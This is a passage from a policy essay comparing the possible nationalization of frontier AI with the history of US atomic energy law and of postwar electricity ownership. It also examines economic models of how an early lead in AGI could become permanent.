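Expected civilian value was probably the biggest reason Congress opened the industry. The National Security Council declared competitive nuclear power a goal of national importance in March 1953. By early 1954, twelve groups of industrial companies and utilities were studying reactors, according to an official progress report, *Part IV*. But when Congress acted, the country still had no viable civilian power project, and none of the Commission's experimental reactors was expected to produce significant civilian power within ten years. By the time of the 1964 law, an industry existed and state ownership of its fuel was becoming expensive.

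The end of scarcity also helped loosen the state monopoly. By 1954 the United States had enough uranium to share some without running down its military stockpile. In 1964 it had more than it needed, and President Johnson cut production of plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission planned to close four of its 14 plutonium reactors.

The loss of the atomic secret seems to explain only part of why Congress opened the industry in 1954. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* connects the 1954 law to the Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953, after which extreme secrecy served much less purpose. The timing fits, but the Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb in 1949. If losing the secret had been enough, Congress might have opened the industry then. Instead, the United States used its uranium to build more weapons.

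Losing the secret did change how the government used its knowledge. Eisenhower regarded American nuclear science as one of the country's "wasting assets", in the words of Holl and colleagues, because other countries would eventually develop their own. It made sense to trade that knowledge for influence while it still had value. By 1961 the United States had signed 14 agreements on nuclear power and 38 on research, with 37 countries and West Berlin. Sharing it also had a military motive. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) said the new law would let the United States give its allies information they needed to defend themselves, including data for training in the use of atomic weapons.

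Foreign competition made nuclear power more urgent, but politicians disagreed about whether the government should build the plants itself. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee thought it would be "catastrophic" to lose the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union, and he wanted the government to build six large plants. Senator Estes Kefauver blamed Eisenhower's reliance on private companies for letting the Soviet Union, Britain and France get ahead. Gore's bill passed the Senate easily in 1956 but failed in the House by twelve votes. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Commission, feared an atomic version of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company.

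So the prospect of economic value gave the government a reason to let civilian uses grow, but it didn't determine who should own the plants. If a few votes had gone the other way, the United States might have built a large public nuclear industry for economic reasons. It chose private ownership partly because Eisenhower and his party preferred it.

### How frontier AI compares

Most of the conditions that made monopoly easy in 1946 don't hold for AI. Private investors funded the leading labs, so the government would have to pay an enormous price to take them over. The labs also sell to businesses and the public, so a law that reserved their technology for the state would shut down services people already use. No other country had an atomic bomb in 1946, whereas Chinese companies already publish capable AI models.

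In AI, only the hardware is scarce and traceable. Advanced chips are physical objects, and large data centers are about as hard to hide as enrichment plants. A model's parameters are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so an inspector checking what a lab holds would not detect the theft.

Today's models clearly have large civilian uses, so AGI's value could be mostly military only if some future system's military power outweighed everything else it did.

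There is still a serious argument for the analogy, starting from Aschenbrenner's point that no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. In 1946 Congress went further and restricted the fissile material itself, because anyone with enough plutonium was close to having a bomb, whatever they planned to do with it. A model that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces would be dangerous in a similar way, even if its owner only wanted to use it commercially. Congress also acted before it knew what the civilian uses would be worth, and it changed the law when it learned more. Supporters of a government AGI project can argue that a temporary monopoly is safer than waiting until private companies already hold the weapon.

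This is a good argument about possession, but it doesn't show that buying a lab would create a monopoly. Congress got its monopoly by banning everyone else from making fissile material, and it could enforce the ban because production was conspicuous. If the government bought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep training their own models. To stop them, Congress would have to ban all private training above some level of capability, and the ban wouldn't stop labs in China. An overly cautious law would also do more harm now than in 1946, because it would interrupt a working industry. The 1946 monopoly delayed an industry that didn't exist yet, and scarce uranium would have held it back anyway.

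The 1964 arrangement for atomic energy may be a better precedent for AI than the 1946 monopoly. By 1964, companies could own reactors and fuel under license, while the government kept the weapons and the enrichment plants. A similar arrangement for AI would let labs keep their commercial models, and the government would hold only a model that could disarm a rival. This would be harder than it was with atomic energy, because regulators can measure uranium enrichment but have no equally reliable way to tell when a model has become a strategic weapon.

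## Models of economic dominance: how a head start in AGI could become permanent

Congress opened the atomic industry to private companies partly because it expected reactors to make the country richer. Some researchers think AGI could let the country that leads in it pull far ahead of every other economy, which cheap electricity was never likely to do for the United States. If they are right, a government has as much reason to care about AGI's civilian uses as it once had to care about the atomic bomb.

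Two works set out the argument in enough detail to check. The first is Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The second is the RAND study by Sytsma, which turns a similar idea into equations and simulates them.

### How a one-year delay becomes a large gap

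Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is a year behind. The follower produces today what the leader produced a year ago, so the ratio of their outputs depends only on how much the leader grew in that year. If output grows continuously at an annual rate g, the leader produces e^g times as much as the follower, where e is about 2.718.

| Growth rate (continuous) | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
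|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 |
| 30% a year | 1.35 |
| 100% a year | 2.7 |
| 300% a year | 20 |

A one-year delay hardly matters when economies grow at 3 percent a year, but at 300 percent, compounded continuously, it leaves the follower with a twentieth of the leader's output.

Fast growth alone doesn't raise the ratio, though. If both economies grow at a steady 30 percent, the leader stays 1.35 times as large. The ratio rises only if growth accelerates or the follower's delay gets longer.

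Davidson relies on acceleration. Today a country can use extra output to buy more machines, but it can't buy more people to work with them. After AGI, it could spend the output on chips and robots that do the work of people. More output would then buy more labor, which would produce more output, and large economies would grow faster than small ones. He illustrates this with a simple formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

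In this formula, Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The formula makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If a leader's economy starts at 1.5 times the size of the follower's, and k is set so that the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year and the follower at 2 percent, the leader is six times as large after 30 years and 51 times as large after 33. The follower is about 17 years behind on the same path the whole time. A few months after year 33, the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth until something stops the acceleration. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

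### What the leader would have to do

Real countries trade, which makes dominance harder. If growth depends on size, a group of countries that trade with each other grows like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

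He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold with the industrial revolution. A similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70 percent. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise from 1 to 8 percent took four centuries, from 1500 to 1900, and ended far short of half. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could meet this condition without any such rise.

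The leader must also be willing to get poorer for a while. No country can make advanced chips by itself, so a leader that cut off trade would have to rebuild many steps of production. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave their shares unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely.

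The hardest condition to meet is stopping other countries from copying. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a chart showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks the chart alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, or take apart a robot or a chip. The leader's own companies would make copying easier by competing to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by telling, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Other companies could then study the robots there.

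To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try.

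One counterargument is that copying may be too slow to matter. If AI lets the leader do ten years of research in a few months, engineers abroad who take a year to dissect a product will end up with something obsolete. This is a good argument if the followers have no comparable AI. But if their AI is only slightly worse, or if they can rent the leader's, they can speed up copying too. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is, and China's openly published models provide some evidence of that.

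Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, worries about much shorter delays. When Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list included no company or government outside the United States, and by late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht thinks the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound. By the same formula as before, such a lag makes the leader 1.05 times as rich at 30 percent growth and 1.65 times at 300 percent, so it matters for the whole economy only if growth is extraordinary. Leicht's argument is stronger for direct contests such as financial trading and cyber conflict, where a very good model can still lose to a slightly better one.

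### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma asks whether a head start would grow or shrink once its original causes had disappeared. He tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, how much computing hardware they have, and how much other capital they have, such as factories. Each gap is a logarithm of the ratio between the two countries. A gap of 0 means they are equal, and a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much. The first equation gives the gap in income per person:

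Income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

The 0.3 is roughly the share of income that goes to capital owners in rich countries. If hardware is scarce, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap, because a country can't use AI without the chips to run it.

At first, the leader enjoys an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

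- Change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- Change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − a penalty if hardware is scarce
- Change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

A negative λ means a gap closes by itself as the follower copies and invests. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. The other parameters describe how a lead in one area adds to a lead in another. Wide deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology is easier to deploy (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ).

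A head start can become permanent in three ways. In the most dramatic, the technology improves itself, so λx is positive and a lead in AI makes the next improvement come sooner. If λx is 0.1 and nothing else affects the gap, the logarithm of the leader's advantage doubles about every seven years. A leader whose technology is twice as good as its rival's will then have technology four times as good after seven years, 16 times as good after 14, and 256 times as good after 21.

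The leader can also pull away when λx and λz are both negative, through what Sytsma calls a deployment flywheel. Better AI leads to wider use, which leads to better AI. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when this loop is stronger than the two rates of catching up:

β × ρ > λx × λz

Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show how the condition works. In his flywheel case, β and ρ are both 0.9, while λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks quickly. In his scaling wall case, where AI progress stalls, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and both λs are −0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

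The remaining way is for the leader to spend its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can. This matters when chips or power plants are scarce enough to limit deployment. If investment responds quickly to profits, the gap grows when:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, scarce hardware stops the leader from pulling away. The product of β (0.2) and ρ (0.4) is 0.08, compared with 0.0225 for the product of the two catch-up rates, so the leader would pull away if it had unlimited chips. But chips are scarce and μ is only 0.05. The left side of the hardware condition is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap closes, although it would take about 30 years to halve. In the flywheel case, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the leader pulls away despite the shortage. Scarce hardware can therefore hold a leader back or protect its lead, depending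 on what share of its income the leader reinvests and how much it learns from deployment.

### Why most of the simulations diverge

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations. In about 20 percent of runs, the follower could eventually catch up. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. A longer head start made such gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs diverged. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent included self-improving technology. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in 80 of the others, and the deployment flywheel alone produced it in two.

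These percentages should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62 percent of runs, all of which diverge. They diverge because λz is always negative in his ranges, so a positive λx makes the right side of the flywheel condition negative, while the left side can't fall below zero. The hardware condition works the same way. If he had drawn λx from −0.30 to 0.10, it would have been positive in only a quarter of runs.

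His other ranges also make divergence more likely. He drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of the two catch-up rates is at most 0.108. He chose the range for β and ρ because there is no evidence about how strong these effects would be.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is only slightly better supported. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software improve about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of this improvement would matter for the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also gives a constant speed for the leader pulling away, whereas λx in his equations describes a speed that rises with the size of the lead. The two match only when the leader's technology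 is already 2.7 times as good as the others'.

In these equations, the follower's ability to catch up also stays the same however far behind it falls. In reality, a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up got faster as the gap grew, the gap might stop growing at some very large size.

Sytsma says his results are not forecasts. They do support the more limited conclusion that self-improving AI isn't strictly necessary for lasting dominance. They also show what to measure, above all whether a lead in AI technology tends to grow or shrink by itself.

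### Whether growth will be fast enough

All of this requires growth far above what rich countries have now, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which growth reaches 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, with others, including one in which it reaches 18 percent by 2045. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply a boost of only about 0.12 percent a year. If he is right, a country that got AI a year late would be about a tenth of a percent poorer.

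According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Acemoglu's reason is that many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for an AI system to learn from. But he was estimating AI's effects over ten years, during which many tasks would be hard to automate. AGI, by definition, could do nearly all cognitive work. His estimate is therefore better evidence that AGI is far away than that AGI would do little for growth.

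A more serious objection is that growth is limited by whatever AI can't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing. The project still takes ten days, and making the AI better won't help. Economists call the slow steps weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites work by Jones and Tonetti which found that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. The paper argues that the last weak link will be humans checking what AI produces, which could prevent runaway growth even if AI did 99 percent of the work.

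Weak links still allow the economy to become much larger. In the example, the project gets done ten times as fast. But they prevent endless acceleration, so a leader that reaches a ceiling stays there while others catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader might use this time to claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This could make a temporary lead permanent, but only for a country that could already build industry in space.

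Davidson and colleagues have also replied to the weak-link argument with their own growth model. They found that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). In the earlier example, AI would have to keep shortening the remaining ten days. Whether automation will spread that fast is an empirical question. Even AI research, which seems one of the easier activities to automate, may run short of human judgment, computing power or data, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for runaway progress, though they are probably getting close.

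Adoption could be slow even if AI improves quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that benchmarks often fail to measure usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability, and that organizations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say it is strange that interest in their thesis surged after people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, because one product update reveals little about AI's long-run path. By the same reasoning, the impressive models released since then don't refute their thesis.

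In Sytsma's equations, slow adoption would mean low values of β and ρ. If both fell from 0.9 to 0.15 in his flywheel case, their product would be 0.0225, less than the 0.04 needed for the leader to pull away. But slow adoption wouldn't protect every follower, because a country that adopts AI even moderately fast could gain a lot if most others adopt it slowly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen in much this way.

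A critical reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts many of their points about benchmarks, reliability and adoption but argues that they understate how far AI could transform human life. This doesn't answer their argument about speed, since a technology can transform human life and still take 50 years to do it. A better reply is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself, including rewriting old software and training staff. It would still have to wait for regulators and factory construction.

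Growth might also fall between these extremes. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared an economy that used AI only to assist people with one that let AI agents work on their own. The agents added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, though a few simulations with extremely fast growth pulled that average above the median of 2.6. Economies where AI did at least 90 percent of the research gained 25 points or more by 2045, while partial automation produced much smaller gains, as the weak-link argument would predict. If agents raised growth from 3 percent to 5.6 percent, a one-year lead would make a country only about 6 percent richer than its rival, but a country that refused to use agents for 20 years would fall much further behind.

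### From output to military power

Neither author extends the argument to military power. Davidson deliberately sets military questions aside, and Sytsma writes that the effect of economic dominance on military power depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

The simplest link between economic size and military power is the budget. Suppose the leader spends 3 percent of its output on its armed forces. If its economy is 1.35 times as large as the follower's, the follower can match that budget by spending about 4 percent of its own output. At 2.7 times, the follower needs about 8 percent, which is heavy but possible, and at 20 times it would need 60 percent. By this measure, a one-year lead changes little at 30 percent growth but would be overwhelming at 300 percent. At the 100-fold gap in Sytsma's simulations, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend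 ten times the follower's entire output each year.

Higher military spending takes years to produce a much larger military. Suppose two countries have equal forces, replace their equipment every 20 years, and spend the same amount each year. If one doubles its purchases, it will have only 5 percent more equipment than the other after a year and 25 percent more after five years. The other country can see this and respond, perhaps by finding allies or building more nuclear weapons. Robot factories could shorten the delay considerably, but a rival would probably notice those too.

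The location of factories also matters, because a government can requisition a plant on its own territory and convert it to make drones. If American companies earn their income by advising German factories, the United States gets tax revenue while Germany gets the capacity to make weapons. The growth that makes the leading country rich fastest may therefore add less to its military power than a smaller boom at home.

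An economy that invents faster can also build better weapons, as well as more of them. Leicht imagines an 18th-century country that kept improving its sailing ships until they met steel steamships, when having more sailing ships would not have helped. Aschenbrenner's argument about the Gulf War is similar, but in Leicht's example the advantage comes from industry in general rather than a secret weapons project. Nuclear deterrence would still limit what the leading country could demand, unless it grew rich enough to afford the kind of disarming strike Pimpale describes.

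### Where ownership comes in

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma says who should own the AI companies. In Sytsma's equations, whether the state or private shareholders own the leading lab matters only if ownership changes how fast the country deploys AI or reinvests its income. A government could raise reinvestment by building data centers itself or by subsidizing companies to build them. If a state-owned lab served its customers badly, deployment would slow and the country's lead might shrink.

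The policies Sytsma tests don't involve ownership either. He simulates the follower acting once the leader is five times as rich. One policy restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, and another uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep its AI out of other markets. Strong restrictions on supplies prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. The 93 percent comes from only about 80 simulations, so it isn't very informative. Restricting the leader's markets was much less effective in both groups. Acting earlier helped more, which is a reason for governments to prepare export controls and similar measures in advance.

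Davidson's argument gives a stronger reason for state control, because the leading country's companies would give away its lead by competing for foreign customers. If they all sold to the same German manufacturers, they would undercut one another, and the manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A single American company could charge far more. A government that wanted to dominate the world economy might therefore want to merge its labs, though export licenses or an export tax could achieve much of the same effect while keeping the labs competing at home.

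Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, including its own country. He supposes the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others catch up with its AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its capital every month. He originally thought this unlikely because he expected capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. He now finds it more plausible, because the company's AI might be well beyond AGI by then, but still unlikely. Long before a company got that far, its government would have strong national security reasons to intervene. This is the clearest case in which economic power alone could justify a government takeover, though breaking up the company early might work just as well.

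A government also has a domestic reason to want a share of these companies. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that labor's share of income stays at 70 percent. That share would then go to whoever owned the AI instead of to workers, and people would depend on what they owned or what the government gave them. A government that relied mainly on wage taxes would need another source of revenue, even if its country led the world.

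## Electricity: used by the whole economy, yet often nationalized

Almost every industry came to use electricity, yet Britain and France nationalized their suppliers after the Second World War, while the United States left most of its supply to regulated private companies. Broad economic value therefore doesn't guarantee that a technology stays in private hands. In Sytsma's model, state ownership matters only through its effect on deployment and investment.

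### Britain's unusual starting point

When Parliament debated nationalization in February 1947, most of Britain's electricity industry was already publicly owned. Hansard's *Electricity Bill* records Emanuel Shinwell, the fuel minister, telling MPs that local authorities ran 362 of the country's 563 undertakings, or 64 percent. Public ownership went back to 1882, when Parliament decided that towns should supply electricity and that companies could do so only for a limited period. From 1888, a town could buy out its local company after 42 years.

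The national transmission network was public too. In 1926 a Conservative government created the Central Electricity Board to build a grid connecting the country's power stations, though towns and companies continued to own the stations. Some Conservative MPs tried to wreck the bill that created the board, and it survived several votes only with Labour's help.

The grid did little to improve local distribution. London alone had 75 electricity suppliers. Neighbors on opposite sides of a street might pay different tariffs, voltages varied from place to place, and many suppliers still provided both direct and alternating current. In the 1930s a committee under Lord McGowan had recommended drastic mergers, but many would have put town-owned suppliers under private companies, and the towns refused.

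Existing law was about to make the fragmentation worse. Shinwell calculated that if towns used all the purchase rights falling due between 1947 and 1956, the country would have 878 municipal undertakings and 148 companies. Bournemouth, which was not a socialist town, wanted to buy the part of its local company that made 85 percent of the sales. The company would have been left to serve a large, thinly populated countryside.

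According to *The Road to Nationalisation* (Hannah, 1979), Parliament passed the Electricity Act that summer, and the state took over on 1 April 1948. A new British Electricity Authority ran the power stations, and 14 area boards sold the power locally. Shareholders received the market value of their shares. Shinwell's original bill only relieved towns of their outstanding debts, because he saw the change as a transfer from one public owner to another. The final Act added £5 million, shared among all the towns, for the disruption of losing their electricity businesses. These terms made nationalization much cheaper than buying a wholly private industry, such as today's AI labs, would be.

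### Why Parliament wanted one owner

Part of the explanation is natural monopoly, where one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose the cables for a street of 100 houses cost £10,000 a year and the power costs £50 a house. One supplier can break even at £150 a house. If a second company lays its own cables at the same cost and takes half the customers, the average cost rises to £250 a house.

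Competition is therefore wasteful, but a single supplier can overcharge. Shinwell complained that dividends of 7 to 10 percent were usual, that some companies paid 15, and that for twenty years any undertaking could make good profits whether or not it was well run. According to Times Higher Education's *All for a good lost clause*, the economic historians James Foreman-Peck and Robert Millward are interested in public ownership largely because such industries are also hard to fund and regulate.

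But natural monopoly explains only why each street should have one supplier, not why the whole country should have one owner or why that owner should be the state. Fragmentation better explains the single owner. Every committee that had looked at the industry wanted larger units, and for almost thirty years towns and companies had blocked each attempt to create them.

Ideology helps explain why the state became the owner. Labour had long promised to nationalize electricity, and one Conservative MP called the bill "pure socialism". Economic historians tend to play this down, though. *Private and Public Enterprise in Europe* (Millward, 2005) compares energy, transport and telecommunications across the continent over two centuries and concludes that others have exaggerated the role of ideology. *The Political Economy of Nationalisation in Britain, 1920–1950* (Millward and Singleton, 1995) describes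 how many moderate, well-informed groups came to expect economic gains from public ownership.

The parliamentary record mostly supports them. The bill passed its second reading by 340 votes to 160, and Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, found surprisingly little serious opposition to it. The Liberals voted for it. A government speaker reminded the House of Lords that Sir John Anderson, chancellor in Churchill's wartime coalition, had publicly favored nationalizing distribution (Hansard, 1947). Conservatives generally agreed that the industry needed reorganizing but had no convincing plan of their own. If they had won the 1945 election, they would probably have reorganized it too, though perhaps by merging undertakings into regional companies.

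Coleman puts more weight on war planning. A connected grid can reroute power if bombs, strikes, sabotage or an accident cut off a station, and he argues that governments cared more about this security than about efficiency. In one of his examples, connecting a wartime factory to the grid would have cost £131,500, while a cable to the nearest power station would have cost £89,000. A Conservative MP cited the figures as evidence of waste, but Coleman replies that the cheaper cable would have left the factory without power if that one station failed.

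This explains well why the state built the grid, but it explains the 1947 Act less well, because the grid was already public and had kept working through the war while hundreds of owners ran the power stations and local networks. Shinwell's speech was almost entirely about tariffs, voltages, profits and investment. He appealed to the "national interest", but as Coleman notes, he never made clear what he meant.

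Postwar reconstruction gave the government a more immediate reason to nationalize. In the winter of 1947 coal ran short, and the government banned households from using electricity for several hours a day. Shinwell wanted to let the new Authority borrow £700 million, including at least £200 million for power stations and about £400 million for distribution, much of it in the countryside. Robert Hudson, who led the opposition to the bill, objected that the disruption would come at once and the benefits only later. He had a point, since a change of owner could not end the shortages of steel and generating plant that were holding back construction.

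### France and the United States

France's electricity industry was mostly private at first. In March 1944 the National Council of the Resistance, which united the main groups fighting the German occupation, called for the nation to take back the great monopolies, including sources of energy. The Constituent Assembly nationalized electricity and gas on 8 April 1946. A new state company, Électricité de France, took over most generation and nearly all transmission and distribution, while some town-owned networks and small producers stayed outside it. The preamble to the constitution adopted that October requires any enterprise that becomes a national public service or a de facto monopoly to become public property. Reconstruction also mattered, and the Monnet Plan, France's first postwar investment program, made electricity a priority.

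From 1907, American states regulated the same monopoly through commissions that let a private utility keep its local monopoly but controlled its prices. Both countries also had trouble with holding companies, which owned many utilities and could profit by overcharging them for equipment and advice. Shinwell cited such abuses to argue for nationalization. Congress responded to the abuses in 1935 with a law that broke up the largest holding companies but left their utilities private. Investor-owned companies still serve about 70 percent of American customers.

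The federal government did own some power plants. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, develop a poor region and aid national defense. The government already owned a dam and nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which it had built during the First World War to make explosives. The Authority later supplied electricity to the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. To electrify farms elsewhere, the government mostly lent money to cooperatives. The share of American farms with electricity rose from about one in ten in the mid-1930s to about nine in ten by the early 1950s.

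Natural monopoly gave all three governments a reason to control electricity supply, but didn't require them to own it. Britain nationalized because its largely municipal industry could not reorganize itself, and France because a wartime coalition was hostile to private monopolies. The United States had neither condition and could make regulation work well enough.

### What the state left alone

Britain and France nationalized their power stations and power lines, but not the factories that used the electricity or the companies that made motors and cookers.

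Most of the economic gain from electricity came from its use by businesses that stayed private. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains that a factory saved little energy by replacing its steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building around the flow of work. In American manufacturing, electric motors went from under 5 percent of installed horsepower in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919. Owning every power station would not have let a government reorganize the factories.

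Nationalizing electricity was a way to spread it to customers whom private suppliers had little reason to serve. Running a line to a remote farm costs a lot, and the farm buys little power. A national board can cover the cost with revenue from city customers, and it can impose one voltage so that the same appliance works everywhere.

The British government's bill went slightly beyond electricity supply. It allowed the boards to sell and install appliances, because many working-class families could afford a cooker only in installments and landlords often refused to pay for wiring. It also allowed them to manufacture equipment, a power Shinwell wanted mainly as a threat in case private manufacturers demanded unreasonable prices.

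Nationalization gave ministers only limited control over the industry. Labour set up the Authority as a public corporation, owned by the state but run by independent managers. It had to break even over a period of years without seeking a profit. In an early dispute, Hugh Gaitskell, Shinwell's successor, wanted to charge more at peak times to reduce power cuts. The Authority preferred to keep bills low, and Gaitskell gave way (Woodhouse, *Power Failure*, 2026).

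The state later took more control of the industry. From 1956 the Treasury lent it capital directly. Chancellors asked for price and wage freezes, though in 1961 the electricity boards broke one under pressure from the unions. By then the Treasury expected the industry to earn a set return on its capital, and the head of the Electricity Council accepted 8 percent. Woodhouse interprets these changes as the collapse of the original design within two decades. An AI lab nationalized to make AI cheap for everyone might change in the same way, because a government short of money would be tempted to use it to raise revenue.

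### How electricity changed armies

Electricity also affected military power, but mostly in ways people did not foresee. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill a whole army at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumors of a German "death ray", asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into the idea. He thought such a weapon unlikely and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead, which led to British radar.

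Ding and Dafoe use this history to argue that general-purpose technologies have broad, slow and largely indirect effects on war. Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radios and aiming naval guns, and none of these was decisive by itself. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, but many of the most important military uses of electricity came in the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

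Electricity also added to military power indirectly, through factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Cheap electric power helped make this possible, although wartime spending and new factories must also have mattered a great deal.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that a country needs a strong civilian industry to benefit fully from electricity. Their main evidence is Russia before 1917. The Russian military was the country's largest buyer of electricity, and it trained scientists, tested equipment and tried to create a domestic industry. Japan sent officers to study Russia's electric mines, and the Russians pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had too few electrical engineers and imported critical components. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt its messages, so the Germans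 learned its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was poor in many respects, so electricity might not be why its military fell behind. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, and find that Russia was much closer to Britain in that technology. The comparison helps, but it is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines. One pair of countries also can't establish a general rule. The case at least shows that a military can be an eager early customer for a technology and still fall behind because its country lacks a civilian industry.

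State ownership of the power supply had little to do with electricity's strategic value. Britain was a leader in electronic warfare while hundreds of towns and companies still ran its power stations. During the First World War, the American government restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial areas so that war factories would have enough, and it did not need to own the utilities to do so. According to Ding and Dafoe's paper on strategic assets, electricity mattered most to competition between the great powers from 1890 to 1920. Britain and France nationalized it a generation later, when it no longer gave them much advantage over rivals.

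If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe, who made this estimate in 2021, acknowledged that adoption may be getting faster. It would be faster still if AGI did much of the work. Electricity is also a poor guide to cyber attacks, which need no new factories.

### Looking for the grid in AI

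The case for treating electricity as a utility came from its wires rather than from how many people used it. Everyone uses clothing too, and no government runs it as a utility. People who call AI a utility usually mean that everyone will use it, but the comparison with electricity depends on whether any part of AI is like the wires.

| Part of AI | Closest part of the electricity industry | Room for rivals |
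|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The grid itself | None for local wires, some for power stations |
| Advanced chips | Makers of turbines and generators | Very little |
| Data centers | Power stations | Yes, for companies with enough capital, land and power |
| Base models | Power sold in bulk | Yes, at present |
| Applications | Motors and appliances | Plenty |

AI has no real equivalent to local wires. Customers reach a data center through internet connections they already have, so a new supplier doesn't need to dig up the street. A business can often switch models by changing its software, although this may take some testing.

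*Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025) argues that private ownership works better where a newcomer can obtain the capital, materials and skills to start a competing business, and favors public ownership where a natural monopoly, a network or scarce expertise keeps newcomers out. It reports that electricity bills are lower where the grid is public and customers can choose a public supplier, though ownership may not be the reason, because countries differ in many other ways, such as how much hydropower they have.

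By this test, chips are the best candidate in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But neither the United States nor China can nationalize a company in Taiwan or the Netherlands. Data centers are a weaker candidate, because several companies compete to build them. The power lines that feed data centers are a natural monopoly, and governments already own or regulate them.

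### Whether base models are a natural monopoly

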